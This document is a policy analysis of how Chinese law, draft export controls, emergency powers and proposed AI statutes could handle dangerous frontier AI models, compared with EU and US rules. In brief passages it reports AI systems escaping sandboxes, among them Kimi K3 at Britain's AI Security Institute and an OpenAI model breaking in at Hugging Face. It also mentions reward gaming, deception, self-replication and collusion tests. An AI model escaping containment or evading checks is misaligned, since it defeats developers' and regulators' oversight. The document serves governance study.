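The thresholds identify a result that should stop a project, which TC260's framework and the scholars' draft laws do not. They depend on what a model can do and how someone could use it to cause harm, so a developer can apply them before release.

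The laboratory tested leading Chinese and foreign models of the time in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AIs. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks. None reached the yellow line for cyberattacks, but the break-ins of 2026 show that this finding is now badly out of date.

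The framework is voluntary. A developer that adopted it would still have to decide which tests show that its model has crossed a risk threshold, and would have a strong commercial reason to interpret an unclear result as showing that it hadn't.

### Which companies publish policies and test results?

By late 2025, no leading Chinese developer was known to have published a full frontier safety policy, a plan that links dangerous capabilities to specific safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an American organisation that tests AI models, listed twelve developers with such policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, cited safety frameworks for five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai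 or Alibaba Cloud.

Both surveys are about a year old, and Chinese companies have done more since. The September and October 2026 headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report several steps. The table combines these with earlier evidence.

| Company | Safety measures reported | Frontier safety policy in the late-2025 surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Report on alignment, adversarial testing and content screening (2025) | None found |
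| DeepSeek | Work to stop agents gaming their rewards (2026) | None found |
| Z.ai | Staged release of its GLM-5.3 model (2026) | None found |
| Moonshot AI | Limits on the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks (2026) | Not on METR's list |
| ByteDance | New safety department (2026) | Not on METR's list |

Z.ai can still change its mind during a staged release, while access is delayed or limited. Moonshot's limits protect the service it runs, but would be hard to enforce on weights that others have downloaded.

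Test results are more common than policies. Five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to a Concordia AI report of July 2026 cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The other five may have tested in private, but outsiders cannot tell. Research is growing faster than disclosure, with monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rising by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

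Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around Shanghai's annual AI conference, offers one explanation: Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority. If so, they will test for whatever regulators ask about, which so far has mostly been content. Several people told the think tank that American limits on computing power could also undermine safety work.

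Outsiders can fill part of the gap, since anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Concordia AI, which runs an independent platform for evaluating frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. But such tests usually come after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights.

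### The safety institute network

China's nearest equivalent to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own testers, is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025. Its members include CAICT, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment described the network's creation as a victory for a group of Chinese specialists who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but was unsure how much influence the network would have at home. Carnegie saw the Shanghai conference of July 2025 as an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow. The network presented the expanded industry commitments there, which companies could sign but which were too vague to enforce.

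CnAISDA can bring researchers together, represent China in discussions abroad and encourage companies to test their models. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, order a test or delay a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the bodies that know how to test models often lack the authority to regulate them.

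The members have more influence through their other roles. CAICT advises the industry ministry, and Zhou Bowen leads both Shanghai AI Laboratory and TC260's safety group. Zhou's group could propose the laboratory's red lines as a recommended standard, and the CAC could then ask for the results of tests against them when a company files a model. That would give the red lines practical force without a new statute, but only for models that companies want to offer to the public.

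## What could the state do about a dangerous model under existing powers?

Chinese officials have binding powers over technology exports, emergencies, online services and foreign investment, and could use any of them against a dangerous AI model. They designed few of these powers to address risks from frontier AI. Export controls proposed in October 2026 come closest. They would cover large models based on size and ability, but only when the technology leaves China.

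### The draft export controls

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the current list, whose last revision added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. Six of the AI entries would be bans and 17 would require a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The entries closest to frontier risk are these:

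| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code, above set thresholds, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and used to provide services | Ban |
| High-performance AI agents intended mainly for those sensitive systems | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Licence |
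| Core technology of the largest or leading models | Licence |
| Large models trained on "important data" and used to provide services | Licence |
| Agents' planning, use of tools and cooperation with other agents, above set thresholds | Licence |

The list is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's regulations on technology imports and exports, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains. Two ministries write the list, but it has more force than most AI rules because its penalties come from higher law and are not subject to the low cap on fines under departmental rules. Under the regulations, officials can confiscate the income from an illegal export and fine the exporter one to five times that amount. Serious cases can be prosecuted.

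### How do the tests for large models combine?

The core technology of a large model includes its weights, key checkpoints saved during training, source code and architecture. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export any of these if the model met one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

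The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the parameter test differently, as covering models that were trained on "important data" and also have at least 2 trillion parameters. Under that version, a company could freely export a huge model trained only on ordinary web pages. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate entry, and National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) likewise says that any one of the three tests is enough. The Commerce Ministry's published answers, which IT Home reproduced, do not list the tests, so they do not settle the point. The two legal analyses are probably right, because they agree with each other and go through the draft's entries in more detail than the newspaper does.

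Important data is, broadly, information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. A model trained on it would fall outside that entry if the data was lawfully public, or if such data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer met several safety conditions. Neither exception would exempt a model that also met one of the three tests for large models.

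For now the parameter test matters most. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, found that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by late October, and that the most any had used was about a fifth of that. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small part of their network for each task, which keeps the number of operations down. But a developer could avoid the parameter test by keeping a model just below 2 trillion parameters.

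The ranking test is much vaguer, and the ministries do not name a ranking body. They would count results from "mainstream" evaluators and large industrial platforms, on measures that include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. A model could therefore need a licence because it was widely used or among the ten safest.

None of the three tests measures danger directly. The Commerce Ministry says the AI controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but ChinaTalk sees the entry on large models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property and the entries on cyber capabilities mainly as security measures. The proposed treatment of open releases supports ChinaTalk's view, at least for large models.

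### Open releases and hosting abroad

According to the Commerce Ministry, the need for an export licence depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers who use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app receive only its answers, so the company would not need a licence. It also would not need one for a "lightweight" version that runs on a customer's own device, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight". Installing the full model abroad would require a licence. If the company installed it on its own cloud servers abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control, the licence could be automatic.

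Open-source releases could also get automatic licences, granted almost as soon as the company applied. Technology that is already public would need no licence. National Law Review points out that this exemption does not cover a first release, so a company would still have to apply before posting the weights of a restricted model. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to release large models before the list becomes final.

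This arrangement is poorly suited to frontier risk. A company can switch off a model on its own servers abroad but cannot recall published weights, yet both kinds of export could get the same easy licence. The ministry has not yet set the conditions for the automatic procedure, so it could still exclude dangerous models. Technologies in the banned group would not qualify.

The list is not final. Public comment closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. But one part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports they had begun but not finished by then. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for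 use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. It is a filing rather than a request for approval, and each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

### Emergency powers

The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. The event must be sudden, cause or threaten serious harm to society, and call for emergency measures. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would probably qualify, whether or not an AI model had carried it out. Governments could then ban the use of equipment, close premises and halt business activity that might make the harm worse. In a public security emergency, they can also control the electricity supply in a specific area, which could stop a data centre. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council can approve temporary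 limits on network communications in a specific region.

These powers are strong when the model runs on known computers in China, but they are harder to use when it has only produced an alarming test result, because nothing sudden has happened. If an emergency is likely, governments may issue warnings and take some precautions, though someone has to tell them about the risk first.

The law requires every organisation to deal promptly with hazards and to report emergencies that might arise on its premises. An official could argue that this covers a dangerous model. But the duty depends on other rules for its details, and no known rule lists AI capabilities among the things to report.

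The Party's Central Committee and the State Council mention AI safety in the national emergency plan they reissued in early 2025. They tell officials to prepare for AI risks but give them no new powers over developers. No published plan is known to name the agency that would order a model's shutdown. The CAC coordinates the response to major cybersecurity incidents under a separate plan from 2017, so it would probably take the lead if a model attacked computer networks. It is less clear which agency would lead if a model helped someone make a pathogen.

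On 6 November 2026 the NPC Standing Committee amended Article 29 of the Emergency Response Law, which deals with planning for emergency systems. It replaced a reference to departments at county level and above with one to departments at provincial level and above, a change unrelated to AI. The same decision amended 14 other laws, many of them also to adjust who draws up official plans, and a presidential order brought the changes into force that day. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) named only the Emergency Response Law among the 15. It also reported that lawmakers had ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they did in a separate vote.

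SBS reported that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI risks and communicating about incidents. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* describes these as incidents that could threaten national security.

### Suspensions, security reviews and summonses

Regulators can suspend a public AI service that breaks the generative AI measures. Under the deep synthesis provisions, internet, telecoms or police officials who find a relatively large information security risk can tell a provider or its technical supplier to stop registering users or suspend other parts of the service, even if nobody has broken a rule. Under the generative AI measures, inspectors can also require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help. But officials could not easily use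 these powers against a model that a company kept to itself.

Security reviews are more intrusive for a company. The 2015 National Security Law provides for reviews of key technologies and internet products that may affect national security, a category broad enough to include an AI model. But the established procedures cover narrower subjects, such as foreign investment, the purchase of network products for critical infrastructure, and large platforms' handling of data.

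These reviews can still have drastic results. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi, and two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. It fined Didi about 8 billion yuan the following year. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. The NDRC led a security review that reversed the sale, according to ChinaTalk. The new registration rules cover such deals because they apply when Chinese technology comes under foreign control.

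Officials often start with a summons (约谈), a meeting where they tell a company's managers what to change. The Cybersecurity Law allows provincial and national departments to summon a network operator's head when they find a relatively large security risk, and the company must then fix the problem. A summons can have large effects without a formal penalty. In November 2020 financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of the payments company Ant Group, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended its huge share offering the next day.

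The Party can also act without any of these procedures. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission, many large companies have Party committees, and local officials influence a developer's access to land, electricity and public contracts. A call from a senior official could probably delay a model's release as effectively as a written order. Such calls leave no public record, so outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, officials have used them to deal with a dangerous capability.

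### Does a state with this much discretion need a detailed statute?

Arguably, China needs no detailed law on frontier risk. Its officials stopped Ant's share offering in one day and had Didi's app removed in two, and a developer could hardly refuse a similar demand. Unlike fixed rules, discretion also lets officials respond to dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. And a company cannot design a model to stay below an unwritten limit, as it could with a limit of 2 trillion parameters.

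But Ant had published a prospectus, Didi's app was on millions of phones, and the sale of Manus was public, so regulators knew what they wanted to stop. They may not know about a dangerous ability that a developer discovers in its own laboratory. The developer does not have to test for such an ability, and no rule clearly requires it to report one that it finds.

Broad discretion can make this worse. A company that expects officials to halt a project whenever they hear of a risk has a reason to avoid running the test or recording the result. A statute could reduce that fear by specifying what happens after a report and protecting companies that report promptly. It would also settle which agency has to act. At present, the CAC, the industry ministry, the police and the Commerce Ministry could each reasonably treat a dangerous unreleased model as another agency's responsibility.

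Officials have informal sources of information. Party members work at the developers, companies talk to regulators when they file their services, and the security services can make their own inquiries. The government might well hear about an extraordinary model at a famous company this way, but these sources are less dependable for a small company, or for a capability whose importance the staff do not recognise. China's existing powers are therefore probably enough to stop a danger senior officials know about, but they are not well suited to finding one.

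### A model that is very good at hacking

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. Before release, its testers find that the model can break into well-protected computer systems with little human help.

The company needed no permission to train the model, and any ethics review by its own committee may have come before anyone knew what the model could do. If the company trained the model in a data centre abroad, it may have had to send source code and other core technology out of China. Exporting that technology could require a licence under the draft, although a company using its own overseas data centre could get one automatically.

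After the test, the company can let its engineers and automated agents in China use the model. The generative AI measures exempt internal use, and the export controls do not apply because nothing has left the country. If the model found unknown flaws in other companies' software, rules from 2021 would restrict the company from publishing them or disclosing them to foreigners, but would only encourage it to report them. If an employee used the model to break into someone else's network, the police could act under the Criminal Law. If an agent did so without instructions, prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that anyone intended the crime.

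Officials have much more control once the company wants to offer a public chatbot in mainland China, because the CAC can hold up the filing. But the company could pass the standard tests, which mostly concern content, without mentioning the model's hacking ability. If the CAC learned of it, it could summon the managers or suspend the service. A suspension would protect the public from the chatbot, but the company would still have the model.

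Next, the company decides to post the weights online for anyone to download. It is unclear whether the filing rules cover this. The company probably has to register with the Commerce Ministry first, because an open licence lets people abroad use the technology. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. Registration would give the ministry some warning but no power to refuse.

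Under the draft list, the result would depend on how officials classified the model. With 2.5 trillion parameters, it would need a licence, which could be automatic for an open release. If officials also classified it as a tool for generating malicious code, and it met the thresholds, exporting it would be illegal. This would be the clearest power in any of the rules to stop the release, and the only one based on what the model can do. The company would probably reply that it had built a general-purpose model, not an attack tool. It might also argue that the model only finds vulnerabilities, which would return it to the group that needs a licence.

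The fine could be small because officials calculate it from the illegal income, and a free release may not earn any. The threat of prosecution would probably deter managers more than the fine.

The company could instead reach customers abroad in several ways. Giving a foreign customer the weights would require an ordinary licence under the draft, while hosting the model on the company's own foreign servers would probably qualify for an automatic one. If the company kept the model in China and sold access only to foreigners, it would need neither an export licence nor a filing under the generative AI measures. It could then sell a foreign hacker access to one of China's most dangerous models without needing permission from any Chinese regulator. Knowingly helping the hacker would be illegal, but the export rules would not require the company to screen for such customers.

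| Stage | Power | What triggers it | Authority | Penalty or other consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in China | Ethics review | Work that may pose ethical risks | The company's committee; outside experts for listed activities | None known for a dangerous capability |
| Internal use | No specific power known; summons possible | Officials learn of a large security risk | CAC or another department | Order to fix the problem |
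| Public service in China | Security assessment and filing; suspension | A service that could sway opinion; a violation or a large information security risk | CAC, with telecoms and police officials | Delay or suspension; fines if the company breaks the law |
| Release of weights, current rules | Registration before export | Licensing the technology for use abroad | Commerce Ministry | None known for failing to register |
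| Release of weights, draft rules | Licence, possibly automatic; ban if it counts as malicious-code technology | At least 2 trillion parameters; ability to generate malicious code above the thresholds | Commerce Ministry | One to five times illegal income; possible prosecution |
| Hosting abroad, current rules | Registration before export | Licensing or transferring the technology abroad | Commerce Ministry | None known for failing to register |
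| Hosting abroad, draft rules | Licence, possibly automatic on the company's own servers | Moving restricted technology out of China | Commerce Ministry | One to five times illegal income; possible prosecution |
| Access from China for foreign users only | No approval required | None | None | None, unless the company knowingly helps an attacker |
| After a major attack | Emergency measures | A sudden event that causes or threatens serious harm | Local governments or the State Council | Closure of premises, limits on equipment or networks |

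## Would a unified AI law close the gaps on frontier risk?

A unified AI law could close most of the gaps, but only if it contained duties that the scholars' drafts leave out or leave vague. An effective system for controlling frontier risk, whatever its legal form, has to do six things:

1. Identify dangerous models, preferably before training ends.
2. Make developers test a model before their own staff and agents use it, and again before release.
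3. Keep the weights safe from thieves.
4. Make developers report incidents, including those that harm nobody outside the laboratory.
5. Protect whistleblowers, because employees may know of a danger that their managers would rather not report.
6. Give an authority the power to stop a model's use or release in time.

To decide whose tests to check and what to stop, officials need to know which models are dangerous.

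### What the EU, California and New York require

These three places regulate the developers of the most capable models directly, so their laws are a useful yardstick.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations in training | 10^25 or more; the European Commission can add other models | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties begin | No minimum | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
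| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | No fixed deadline; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
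| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |

California's law goes furthest on developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026, *Zooming In On AI*). These include the risk of a model evading its developer's control. The framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights, but each company chooses its own tests and limits. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

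The EU AI Act is stronger on enforcement but weaker on activity inside the laboratory. It requires providers to evaluate their models, test them against attack, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft. But Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the Act mostly does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. An incident in a test environment might therefore not be covered. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also finds important limits in the reporting duty, and uses the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face to argue that regulators should interpret that duty broadly.

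Other American rules would fill some of these gaps. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to a law firm's overview (Tam, *United States*, 2026). Bills in Congress would add evaluations before release and ways to shut down a dangerous system, but none has passed.

China could not simply copy the thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, notes that governments still disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often delayed legislation. Estimates of training compute suggest that California's threshold would cover none of the Chinese models released by late October 2026, while the EU's would cover at least the largest.

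### The case for a statute

In a commentary for the Hunan news site Rednet, Fu Xinhao, Chang Le and Su Hong (2026) complain that China's existing rules respond to single problems and particular settings, with no authoritative AI law above them. They quote the new five-year plan, which calls for a risk management system covering AI's entire life cycle, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They take that cycle to run from design and training to a model's retirement.

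The current rules on generative AI apply only once a service reaches the public. The agencies that issued them could narrow the exemption for research and internal use themselves, because it is in a departmental rule. But without a penalty in higher law, they could impose only a small fine on a company that ignored the resulting duty. They also could not make the company wait for permission, because under China's Administrative Licensing Law a departmental rule cannot create a licensing requirement.

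The scholars' drafts of an AI law allow fines of 4% or 5% of a company's annual revenue, far more than California or New York could impose on a large developer. Fines that large would give a company a financial reason to delay a release while it finished testing.

Zhou Hui, who leads the Model AI Law project, also wants a statute to settle who is responsible. In an essay summarised by AI Safety in China in late 2025, Zhou described the current system as fragmented, with poor coordination, weak implementation and unclear authority. Zhou rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later. A law could give one agency authority over the most capable models, but the agency would still need to recruit people who can test them.

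Companies would benefit from a clear statute that set out in advance what they must report, to whom, and what they may publish. The Chinese developer Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, saying all were already public. It later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (2026).

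Colville also found that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy. China's 2025 cybersecurity rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. A statute could protect whistleblowers while still keeping their reports from the public, as long as they had a safe way to reach a regulator.

### The case against a statute

Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar who favours regulating by sector first, fears that a general law would contain little more than empty principles. Zhi told Legal Daily that China already had the beginnings of a risk-control system covering AI's whole life cycle, and that officials should make full use of existing laws to maintain safety. This overstates how well the current system covers frontier risk, because a developer can still train a dangerous model and use it internally without a clear duty to test it for dangerous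 capabilities.

The worry about empty principles is better founded. When lawmakers added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, they gave developers no new duties. A longer law could also state principles without adding duties, particularly if its main purpose were to promote industry. Zhi wants any AI legislation to emphasize encouraging innovation, with tolerance for mistakes. Outlook Weekly reported that the new local AI bills all have "promotion" in their titles.

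Supporters of a general law often have goals other than reducing frontier risk. Fu, Chang and Su want it to pursue common prosperity and ideological security throughout. When the Ministry of Justice promised faster legislation in May, the economist Li Changan told Global Times that technology ethics was among the industry's biggest challenges, and also named algorithmic discrimination and data security as priorities. A law could address all of these well without addressing the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen.

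Speed is also a problem. The Cybersecurity Law amendment took three years from the CAC's first draft to adoption, while the generative AI measures took effect four months after their first draft. In a comparison of AI laws for the World Internet Conference, Sun Jin of Wuhan University (2026) finds that technology is outpacing the law worldwide and recommends more flexible tools, such as regulatory sandboxes. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily Online in January that trying to write perfect rules at an early stage was unrealistic and could stifle the technology.

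Agencies could do more with the tools they have. Kwan Yee Ng, a governance specialist at Concordia AI, pointed out in the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China* that regulators worried about biological weapons could ask developers to cover the subject in the self-assessments they already submit when filing. This would need no new statute and could start quickly. But it would reach only models that companies have to file, and usually only when the companies are about to launch a service.

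The planned mandatory standard for AI agents is another example. In a Reuters article carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, Concordia AI chief executive Brian Tse said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The draft export controls describe dangerous abilities in more detail. *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* (Colville, 2026) reports that the proposed ban on exporting powerful cyber AI covers systems with high success rates at escaping sandboxes, copying themselves and producing malicious code. Two ministries wrote those criteria without waiting for an AI law, so officials don't need one to define a dangerous model.

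Speed matters most for test methods and thresholds, which go out of date as models improve. The basic duties to test, report and protect weights can last much longer. Lawmakers could put those duties in a statute and let an agency update the technical details, as the European Commission can with the EU's computing threshold. Version 3.0 of the Model Law also partly addresses outdated rules. It would require the government to review AI rules and change or abolish those that hinder innovation or compromise safety, according to AI Safety in China.

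### Which functions would the scholars' drafts supply?

Neither of the two complete drafts performs all six functions. The table combines the known provisions of the Model Law's different versions.

| Function | Model Law | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identify dangerous models | Partly: a negative list, with no fixed test of capability | Partly: a "critical AI" category, with its levels left blank |
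| Test before internal use | Partly: for AI on the list | Partly: regular assessments for general-purpose AI, but no test required before internal use |
| Test before release | Yes, but no specific tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, but no specific tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Secure the weights | No specific duty known | General duties to monitor attacks and vulnerabilities |
| Report incidents | Yes | Yes, with fuller duties for critical AI |
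| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, since version 3.0 | No |
| Stop a model | Yes: refusal of a licence, or an order to suspend | Partly: mainly after a serious violation |

The Model Law comes closer, mainly because of its licence and its protection for whistleblowers. Version 3.0 would require developers to have internal reporting channels and central government departments to set up their own. It would protect people who report major potential harms or legal violations such as deliberately distorting the results of a safety assessment. Retaliation against them would carry a penalty.

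The Scholars' Draft by Zhang and colleagues would give regulators useful powers of investigation. Officials could question developers, copy their records and inspect their premises. With approval, they could also seize equipment if they had evidence of its use in illegal AI development. But the draft does not make it illegal to develop a model with a dangerous capability, so officials would need evidence of some other violation to seize the equipment used to develop one. The draft also exempts scientific research and free open-source AI, and leaves military AI to separate rules.

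The largest omission in both is a specific duty to test for dangerous capabilities. The Scholars' Draft provides for a national evaluation platform with shared datasets and standards, which could host such tests. Chinese institutions can run some of them. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models and rated two as high-risk. AI Safety in China reported that non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT also found that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks. If a statute required only a "safety assessment", Chinese developers would probably continue to test mostly for what regulators already check.

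Weight security is easier to add. Lawmakers could require companies to protect weights more strongly as models become more capable, and to report the theft of dangerous weights even if nobody had yet misused them. These requirements would not help once a company had published the weights, so they would have to accompany a decision on whether publication was safe.

Zhou has proposed going beyond the Model Law by giving the State Council legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI, citing warnings that a misaligned superintelligent system could threaten human survival. Under Zhou's proposal, this "safety valve" would come after a comprehensive law and have strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagreed on whether such a law was needed yet. The power would be valuable in an emergency, but the State Council could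 use it only if someone had found and reported the danger.

### Could an amendment do the same work?

Lawmakers could build on Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. They would need to define the models it covers, name an agency, require tests and reports, and add a penalty. This would be faster than writing a general law and would give the duties the same legal rank as a general law would.

It is hard to find the right law to amend. The Cybersecurity Law is a natural place for rules on hacking and stolen weights, but a poor one for rules on biological weapons. Lawmakers could put the biological tests in the Biosecurity Law, but a developer would then face separate rules, and perhaps separate regulators, for the same model. AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that Zhang Linghan has supported updating existing laws such as the Road Traffic Safety Law. That works well for self-driving cars, but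 general-purpose models have no equivalent law to update.

### A State Council regulation on frontier models

A State Council regulation limited to frontier models is probably the quickest way to cover most of the six functions, because it would not need three readings in the legislature. It would outrank departmental rules, so it could apply to research and internal use, which the generative AI measures exempt. It could also create a licence where no statute had done so, set higher fines than departmental rules can, and put one agency in charge.

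The drafters of a unified AI law would have to choose between regulating models and regulating companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend that frontier statutes cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. The same approach could work in a regulation. It would let officials supervise a company's security, internal use and reporting before they knew which of its models would prove dangerous. But a revenue threshold like California's could miss a small company with a very capable model. A workable Chinese rule might cover large developers automatically and add any company whose model crossed a computing or capability threshold.

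For those companies, the regulation could require:

- notice to the regulator before a large training run;
- tests for help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and for loss of control, before wide internal use and before release;
- protection of the weights, and a report within a few days if someone steals them or an agent escapes its test environment;
- a confidential channel for employees, with fines for retaliation;
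- a pause if a model fails a test, with the regulator able to extend it.

This would be narrower than either scholars' draft and more useful for addressing frontier risk. It would not apply to ordinary AI companies, which partly answers the objection that a general law would burden the whole industry.

A State Council regulation could not create new crimes or, probably, a new scheme of civil liability, and military AI would require separate rules. Regulations can also be slow. The 2017 Cybersecurity Law required the State Council to define critical infrastructure and how it would be protected, but the resulting regulation did not take effect until September 2021. The State Council's 2026 plan lists no regulation with AI in its title.

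Any of these instruments would also force China's leaders to make a decision about open-weight models that they have reasons to avoid. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* (2026), the analyst Kendra Schaefer and host Andrew Polk discuss how open models have become part of China's geopolitical position. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now use Chinese base models. According to the programme's summary, only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open releases, and Beijing's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would then close off access rather than share what had happened. A power to stop a release would have little effect if officials would not use it until after such an incident.
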